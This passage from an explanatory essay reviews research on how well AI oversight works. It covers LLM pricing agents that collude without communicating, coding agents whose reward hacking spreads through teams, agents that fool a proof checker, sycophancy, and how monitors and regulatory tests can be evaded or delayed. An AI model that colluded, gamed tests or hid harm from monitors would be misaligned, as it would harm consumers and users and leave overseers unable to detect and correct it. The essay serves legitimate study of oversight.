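Other researchers questioned how much this experiment showed. Den Boer and others, cited by Hartline and colleagues, found too little evidence that such programs systematically learn to collude. The programs also needed about a million steps to settle, which would take about 114 years at one price change an hour. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) has since shown that more advanced algorithms can learn collusive pricing much faster, though only in some runs.

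Language models don't need that training period. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices for two competing firms over 300 periods. The agents saw both firms' prices and their own sales, but nobody told them how demand worked or suggested that they cooperate. One version of the instructions stressed long-run profit, and the other added that undercutting a competitor usually means selling more.

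Both versions led to prices above the competitive level, and the version that stressed profit led to higher ones, sometimes above what a monopolist would charge. In the latest version of the paper, from August 2026, the researchers repeated that condition with GPT-5.2. The table shows the results they give as averages, for a product that costs $1 to make:

| | Average price | Average profit per firm |
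|---|---|---|
| Competitive market | $1.47 | $22.29 |
| GPT-4, told that lower prices sell more | $1.69 | $28.62 |
| GPT-5.2, told to focus on long-run profit | $1.79 | $27.19 |
| One monopolist owning both firms | $1.92 | $33.75 |

The transcript of a single pricing decision contained the agent's notes, its reasoning and both firms' prices for the last 100 periods, but not the competitive price. The notes rarely showed signs of collusion. The GPT-4 agents wrote a plan for each of their 25,200 decisions, and fewer than 1% of the plans mentioned a price war. A typical mention was "Try to avoid drastic drops in our price to prevent a price war", which a cautious seller might write without colluding.

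Fish and colleagues tested whether such sentences affected prices by putting them into agents' notes and clearing the rest. The warning about price wars raised prices by about 5% of a monopolist's markup, and sentences about undercutting the competitor lowered them by a similar amount. The warning had less effect on agents with the profit-focused instructions, which suggests that these agents were already avoiding price wars without writing it down. Written plans are therefore evidence, but a judge who relied on them would miss most of what was happening.

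The researchers also looked for punishment in the joint price record. When one firm's price was a dollar higher, the other's next price was about 10 cents higher under the profit-focused instructions and 2 cents higher under the others. This fits a pattern of rewards and punishments, but ordinary competition would produce it too. Under the paper's demand formula, when prices are near the competitive level, a firm that simply chose its most profitable response to a one-dollar increase by its rival would raise its own price by about 42 cents. The persistently high prices are stronger evidence of collusion, but a judge needs to know the market's demand to recognize that they are high.

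Asking the model doesn't help either. When the researchers asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a merchant into collusion, it replied that it wouldn't.

Agents can also avoid competing by dividing up markets. *Institutional AI* (2026) discusses an experiment in which firms run by language models with memory did this without communicating directly. Someone reading one firm's record would see it specializing in certain products, which honest firms often do too. How often self-learning algorithms collude in real markets is still disputed (*Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion*, 2025).

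### Copies that act alike

If two companies use the same model to bid in the same auctions, it may bid similarly for both, even if neither copy knows about the other. When the winner pays its own bid, the seller then earns less on average. Suppose each of two bids is equally likely to be anywhere between $0 and $1. The seller receives an average of 67 cents if the bids are independent, but only 50 cents if they are always identical.

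Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Collusion with Competitive Marginals*, looked for this effect in 20 models from 19 developers. They gave each model three different prompts, as if different companies were using it, and had it bid for 200 rounds at each of several settings. They then removed the part of each bid that the item's features could explain. At one setting, the remainders had a correlation of 0.053 between two deployments of the same model and almost exactly zero between different models. The correlation tended to weaken as they made the models' outputs more random.

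The effect is small. With two bidders and normally distributed bids, a correlation of 0.053 costs the seller about 1.5% of the standard deviation of one bid. Worryingly, a much larger effect could be just as hard to see. Xu and colleagues prove that if each agent's own bids follow an honest pattern, as with the two opposite bidders, no test of one agent's record can catch the colluders, however strong the correlation is.

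Comparing the agents' records can reveal collusion that no single transcript shows, but it works well only if honest agents are nearly independent. Xu and colleagues examined 24 days of auctions on the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, with 77,684 bids from 39 bidders. Ordinary pairs of bidders were so strongly correlated that a test with a 5% false-alarm rate could flag only pairs whose correlation exceeded a threshold of 0.50 to 0.81. More data wouldn't lower that threshold, because the correlations are real rather than sampling noise.

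Xu and colleagues therefore recommend counting a market's independent decision-makers instead of trying to prove a conspiracy. In the Ethereum auctions, 40 bidding identities belonged to only 23 operators. Counting operators instead of identities made a standard measure of market concentration about three and a half times as high. An AI company could easily count its own agents in a similar way, since it knows which ones run on the same model.

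### Testing one seller's record for regret

Hartline and colleagues propose that regulators test pricing algorithms by checking whether each seller's prices make sense as an attempt to maximize that seller's own profit, rather than by looking for an agreement.

Suppose a seller buys an item for $6, charges $10 and sells 50 a day, for a profit of $200. At $9 it would sell 80 and earn $240. A seller that competes will eventually find this out and cut its price. If it keeps charging $10 for months, it is giving up $40 a day, perhaps because it and its competitor both earn more if neither cuts prices.

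The amount given up is the seller's regret. Let p_t be the price in round t, c the cost, and x_t(p) the quantity the seller would have sold at price p. Over T rounds, the average regret is

max over σ of (1/T) Σ_t [(σ(p_t) − c) · x_t(σ(p_t)) − (p_t − c) · x_t(p_t)],

where σ is a rule for replacing prices, such as "whenever you charged $10, charge $9". A seller counts as non-collusive if its regret approaches zero over time.

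The test has to replace each price separately because sellers may know things the regulator doesn't. In one of the paper's examples, a seller can recognize buyers who won't pay much. It charges them $0.30 and everyone else $0.66, the same as its competitor. No single price for all buyers would earn more, so a test against the best fixed price would pass this seller. But it would earn more by replacing every $0.66 price with $0.60, which shows that it is holding back from competing.

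For each round, the regulator needs the price, the quantity sold and the probability with which the algorithm chose each possible price. Nobody can observe what would have happened at other prices, so the algorithm has to try every price occasionally. If a price had a 1% chance of being chosen, the regulator counts each sale at that price 100 times, to make up for the rounds in which the algorithm chose a different price.

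The regulator doesn't need the algorithm's code or any data from competitors. The test uses a very long record from one seller, so it can expose a pattern that no single sale would reveal.

That record may have to be extremely long. The paper proves that the test is reliable after

T = 2 ln(2k²/α) · (kP/r)² · (1/π + 1)²

rounds, where k is the number of possible prices, P is the highest price, r is the acceptable regret, π is the smallest probability of trying any price, and α is the chance of a wrong result. With ten prices, r at 10% of the highest price, π = 0.5% and α = 5%, this comes to about 6.7 billion rounds. A seller that set a new price every second would need 212 years. This is a worst-case guarantee, so a real test might need much less, but it does suggest that the method suits busy online markets better than corner shops.

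*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) removed the requirement that the seller try every price. Where data is missing, this version assumes the highest regret the record allows, so the seller has to show that its regret is low even under that assumption.

A seller can still pass by acting as if its costs were higher. If the seller in the example claims that each item costs $8, charging $10 earns $100 and charging $9 would earn only $80, so its regret disappears. Hartline and colleagues found the same problem in simulations, where Q-learning sellers passed when the regulator accepted too wide a range of costs. The remedy is to investigate the sellers' actual costs.

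*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) shows that near-monopoly prices can arise when one seller uses an algorithm that guarantees low regret and another then optimizes against it. The first seller can pass the test, but Hartline and colleagues note that the second would fail. A regulator therefore has to test every seller, though it can test them one at a time.

The test may not detect copies that act alike. Xu and colleagues found in simulations of a noisy market, where honest bidders already have some regret, that correlated bidders had no more regret than honest ones. They have proved only part of this result, and it depends on the noise being a real failure to optimize.

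The test is also based only on what a seller did, so a seller whose algorithm decides at random whether to collude will pass if the algorithm happens not to. That may be good enough for a regulator who can fine the seller if it colludes later, but not for designers who want to know before release that a system will never cause a catastrophe.

Recent laws in California and New York lean toward banning algorithms from exchanging information through their prices. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, argue that such a ban would backfire. They prove that in some games, a broad class of low-regret algorithms can't avoid generating information that is valuable to the players. A ban on all such information would therefore also catch algorithms that compete properly.

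A regret test seems hard to run on a coding agent. A regulator can work out what a profit-seeking seller would have earned at another price, but nobody can easily list all the other programs an agent might have written and judge how much better each would have been.

### Cheating that spreads in plain view

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents from six leading models. The design and predictions of each experiment were registered in advance. The agents solved programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so correct code always failed it. They were told not to tailor their code to the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't finish.

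When working alone, 7% of GPT-5.6 Luna agents cheated. In teams, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted. Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception among the models, reporting the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the latest code from six neighbours and one planted agent always cheated. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Some of this gap may exist because certain problems tempt every agent in a network to cheat. The experiments that changed only what agents saw are better evidence of contagion. In one, adding a single accepted cheat to the team's record raised the cheating rate of GPT-4.1 agents from 9% to 86%.

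The researcher identified each cheat from a single submission. A program checked the code and test results, and AI readers confirmed what it flagged. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read submissions one at a time and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. The study therefore shows that failures spread from agent to agent, but it doesn't show that a judge would miss them.

Catching the cheating didn't stop it from spreading. The rejected code stayed in the shared record, and 34% of the agents that saw it went on to cheat. Warnings from honest agents helped more. In the networks, they held cheating to 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% when the honest agents stayed silent.

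*Can AI agents police each other?* (Kumari, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind study of 100 agents working on mathematical proofs. One agent found a way to fool the proof checker, and others copied the method from a shared library. But some agents checked the suspicious proofs, warned the rest and suggested fixes.

It isn't clear how strongly cheating spread in the OpenAI incident. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that agents were unlikely to find the message board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat.

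Contagion also undermines calculations that treat failures as independent. In Vaid's experiments, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. The agent in the earlier example, which needs 30 errors to sabotage research, had a one-in-four-million chance of success if its errors were independent. If they came in batches of ten, with one batch per run on average, the chance would be about 8%.

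## Does delayed harm show itself before it is irreversible?

A label that arrives late can still be useful. If a school finds out in June that its AI tutor taught badly all year, it can change the tutor before the next class arrives. But some harm may become visible only once it is irreversible, and no method that waits for outcomes can prevent that harm, however good the judge is.

### What a delay costs

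Learning theorists have calculated how much late feedback worsens a learner's results. They measure regret, which is how much worse the learner does over T decisions than the best fixed strategy would have done. With immediate feedback, standard methods keep regret to about √T, even if the rewards for each option keep changing.

Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, study what happens when feedback arrives D decisions late. One remedy is to run D + 1 copies of the learner in rotation. Each copy makes a decision, and its feedback has arrived by the time its next turn comes. No copy ever experiences a delay, but each makes only T/(D + 1) decisions, so the regret of all the copies together is about

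(D + 1) × √(T/(D + 1)) = √((D + 1)T),

or roughly √(DT).

No method does better in the worst case, because the payoffs might change once every D + 1 decisions, so that news of each change arrives just as the next one happens. This argument assumes that the learner eventually finds out what every option would have earned. For a learner that sees only the results of its own choices among K options, *Improved Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret for Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (2025) gives the best possible order as √(KT) plus the square root of the total delay. If every delay is D, the second term is again √(DT).

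A delay is much cheaper if each option's average payoff stays the same. The learner then wastes roughly its first D decisions and catches up afterwards. In *Online Learning with Local Permutations and Delayed Feedback* (2017), the order for this case is √T + D. Ignoring constants, a million decisions with at most 1 at stake in each give:

| Delay (D) | Regret if payoffs keep changing | Regret if average payoffs are fixed |
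|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 1,100 |
| 10,000 | 100,000 | 11,000 |

Even the worst figure is only 10% of what is at stake, whereas Christiano's low-stakes bound guarantees nothing at a latency of 10,000. So correction can work quite well with late labels, as long as each mistake does harm only at the time it is made.

### Why the bounds don't cover permanent damage

Leaving out any background information the learner receives, the regret in these results is

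max over a of Σ_t r_t(a) − Σ_t r_t(a_t),

where a_t is the learner's choice at step t and r_t(a) is what option a would earn at that step. Both sums use the payoffs that actually occurred. If an agent's first decision bankrupts the company it works for, every option earns 0 from then on, including the best one. The agent's regret is then close to zero, although it has lost everything.

A more sensible measure compares the agent with one that never did the damage, but no learning rule can keep this measure low. Suppose one of two options does permanent damage after 1,000 uses, and the first sign of damage appears only after 10,000 decisions. Until then, the agent has no reason to prefer either option. If it splits its decisions evenly, it will have used the harmful option about 5,000 times before that sign appears. Running the system for longer doesn't help, because the damage is already permanent.

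Slower use can help reveal delayed harm before it is irreversible. If the damage takes a month to show, a system that makes 10,000 decisions a day will have made 300,000 by the first sign of damage, while a pilot that makes 30 a day will have made 900, just in time. This assumes that the damage depends on the number of uses and that someone is looking for the sign.

### What happened to chatbot users

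The best-measured delayed harms from AI are psychological effects on people who talk to chatbots, and even there the evidence is patchy.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Each person was randomly assigned to one of nine conditions, which combined a mode (text, neutral voice or engaging voice) with a type of conversation (personal, impersonal or open-ended). The experiment measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

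*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* found no significant effect of any assigned condition. Its first version, from March 2025, had reported that people who used a voice chatbot were slightly less lonely and less dependent than people who typed. The conversations did differ between conditions, so a judge reading the transcripts could have seen real differences in behaviour that made no detectable difference to the users within four weeks.

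People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse on all four measures, but this may be because lonely people talk to chatbots more. Participants became slightly less lonely and socialized slightly less over the month, but the trial had no group without a chatbot, and Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the season could explain both changes.

This null result is also limited evidence that chatbots don't make people lonelier, because the average participant spent only 5.3 minutes a day with the chatbot, or about two and a half hours over the whole study. If they do, the harm takes more than a month to appear at that level of use, or appears in only a few people.

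Researchers can also look for signs of harm in ordinary use. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used Clio to study 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. A language model rated each relevant conversation for its potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. In severe cases, the AI confirmed delusions, or users left moral judgements or many of their decisions to it.

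Among severe cases, potential to distort beliefs was the most common kind, appearing in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with a hundred million conversations a day would have 76,000 such cases daily. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in less than 1% of those about software.

These ratings mostly measure the risk of harm. Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that harm had happened, such as a user who sent a message the AI had drafted and came back to say "it wasn't me". They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%. They consider these figures a lower bound, since people who regret following a chatbot's advice often don't return to say so. For privacy reasons, they could analyse only single transcripts, so they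 can't say how long the harm usually takes or how it builds up across conversations.

Companies most often check for problems through user ratings, but in a separate set of rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for harm got a thumbs-up more often than average. The share of such conversations also rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why, but the models may have changed, or different people may have started giving ratings.

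OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update, which had done well in tests before release, is the clearest case of a problem that appeared soon enough to fix. OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished it on Friday. By Sunday the company recognized the problem, and it changed the model's instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours.

According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, ChatGPT then had 500 million weekly users, so even two days of use gave the company a very large sample. But in those two days people noticed the flattery. Harm to someone's judgement or marriage would take longer to appear, and restoring the old model did not help users who had already acted on the newer model's advice.

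The flattery was also visible in single replies. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and hadn't told its hands-on testers to look for it. A judge who checked for flattery could probably have caught the problem before release, which supports using better judges. OpenAI prevented delayed harm by recognizing its cause, without waiting to see the harm.

### Labelling risk factors instead of harm

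Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, propose routine monitoring of chatbot conversations. A monitor labels each reply for eight behaviours that could plausibly lead to harm, without trying to decide whether the conversation has hurt anyone, and someone then looks at how the labels accumulate. The behaviours include claiming to be conscious, asking users to stay because the chatbot would miss them, presenting itself as better than human company, and promising to agree with the user whatever the evidence.

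The paper's best detector uses a lightweight classifier to pick out suspicious replies and a language model to check them. On human-labelled replies, about 86% of its flags were correct and it found about 76% of the cases, averaged over the eight behaviours. On ordinary chat logs, the classifier cut calls to the language model by 97%, so a company could afford to run the detector all the time.

Akpinar and colleagues then applied it to 705 conversations from a study of people whose chats showed signs of delusion. Once a risk factor appeared in one reply, it was 3.6 to 7.3 times as likely as usual to appear in the next. They take this as support for adding up labels over time.

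The higher rate of a risk factor after a flagged reply is weaker evidence that risk grows during a conversation than it seems. Suppose a tenth of conversations had the risk factor in half of their replies, at random, and the rest never had it. The factor would appear in 5% of replies overall but in 50% of those that follow a flagged one, a tenfold increase without anything building up. The clustering shows that some conversations are much riskier than others, but it doesn't show that risk grows within them or what happens across months of conversations.

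Some evidence suggests that early signs predict later behaviour. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sets out rules against encouraging unhealthy attachment to a chatbot. It includes 229 real conversations in which ChatGPT's first reply followed the rules and a later one broke them. Newer models broke the rules more often in these conversations than in opening replies, but the models that did best on opening replies generally did best here too. A short test can therefore help to choose between models even if it underestimates how often they break the rules. However, these conversations had at most five turns, and the benchmark excludes rules about long-term interaction.

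The main objection to risk labels is that nobody has shown that they predict harm. Akpinar and colleagues accept this and say the most important next step is to link the labels to people's actual outcomes. This step matters because differences between conversations in the chatbot trial didn't lead to measurable differences between users.

Learning theory makes the same point more precisely. Esposito, Masoudian and colleagues (2023), in *Delayed Bandits*, consider a learner that sees one of S possible signals immediately after each decision and learns the actual loss D decisions later. If the link between signal and loss is stable, meaning that each signal always carries the same average loss, regret is about

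√((K + min(S, D)) × T),

where K is the number of options. If the link can change arbitrarily, regret is about √((K + D)T), exactly as if there were no signals.

Eight yes-or-no risk factors give 2⁸ = 256 possible signals. Suppose there are a million decisions between two options, and each outcome arrives 10,000 decisions late. Observing the signals cuts regret from about 100,000 to about 16,000 if the link between signals and outcomes is stable, but doesn't reduce it if the link is unstable.

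The link between the eight behaviours and harm could well be fairly stable for chatbots that aren't trying to hurt anyone. It is less likely to stay stable if a company trains its model to avoid those behaviours, because training may remove only the signs and leave the harm, as happened when OpenAI trained a model against a monitor of its reasoning. A chatbot that was trying to cause harm would break the link on purpose.

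### Showing raters the consequences first

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) still focuses on outcomes but simulates them. Someone who rates a shopping assistant right after a chat has to guess how the purchase will turn out. The assistant can influence that guess, so training on these ratings rewards it for making customers too optimistic.

An immediate rating reflects how good the customer expects the outcome to be, given what they believe after the chat. In hindsight simulation, a second model, which isn't given what the assistant said about the products, predicts what the customer would probably discover after buying. The rating then reflects how good the outcome would be for the customer, on average, under those predictions. The predictions may be wrong, but the assistant can't make them wrong by misleading the customer.

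They trained one assistant on each kind of rating, using a language model in place of human raters, and then had 200 people shop with one or the other. The assistants knew whether each product met the shopper's requirement, such as an 8K screen, but the shoppers had to ask to find out.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after a simulated outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating right after the chat (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
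| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Decisions people regretted | 64% | 23% |

People couldn't tell the assistants apart at the end of the chat, but one of them left shoppers worse off on average than if they had bought nothing. This is a clear demonstration that a rater may miss a harm that a little foresight would reveal. Showing raters the damage before anyone suffers it could also work for irreversible harm.

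But the simulator has to be able to predict the damage. It is easy to check whether a television has an 8K screen. A simulator that lacked the information that homework help can harm learning would show a student happily solving more problems, and the rater would approve. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not be enough for long, multi-stage processes, which are the ones that matter for slow sabotage.

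MONA's reasoning suggests that raters shouldn't see outcomes at all, since a simulation of the fraudulent company structure from the earlier example might show several years of excellent profits. The two methods guard against different failures, and it isn't obvious which is more common. Hindsight seems better when the AI cheats mainly by misleading the rater about the result, and worse when it can get a good-looking result by bad means.

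### How far this bears on catastrophes

Li and colleagues argue that these moderate harms deserve more attention from people who worry about catastrophes. They use the term "trajectory neglect" for the habit of underestimating harms that depend on a history of use because vivid disasters and single bad outputs are easier to picture and test. A slow harm has no obvious moment of failure, and it's hard to say whether the AI caused it. They argue that finding no bad replies in a sample doesn't show that a system is safe for years of use.

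That inference is invalid, but Li and colleagues don't claim that accumulated harms are as severe as existential ones. They use social media as a source of hypotheses, not as proof that AI will have similar effects. They say accumulated effects may contribute to a later catastrophe, but they don't show how likely this is.

Sharma and colleagues suggest that teams of people and AI may outcompete people working alone, even if the people in those teams increasingly act on judgements that aren't their own. More and more important work would then drift away from what anyone values. They connect this to a scenario in which AI gradually displaces people from the economy and culture until people can no longer steer either. That would be much harder to reverse than a week-long problem with ChatGPT, but they argue for this possibility without measuring it.

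The chatbot cases also have features that a catastrophe might lack. OpenAI could go back to an earlier model, and the sycophantic one did not hide its flattery. An AI that wanted to do lasting damage would try to delay the first visible sign until people could no longer respond.

Another difference is that chatbots harm users separately, so a company can learn from the first thousand people a model misleads and protect the next million. It can also release a new assistant to a few thousand people and wait three months to see how they are doing. A harm to everyone at once gives no such warning. A company can't use a small trial to test what happens when a whole economy depends on AI, because the people in the trial would still have everyone else to fall back on.
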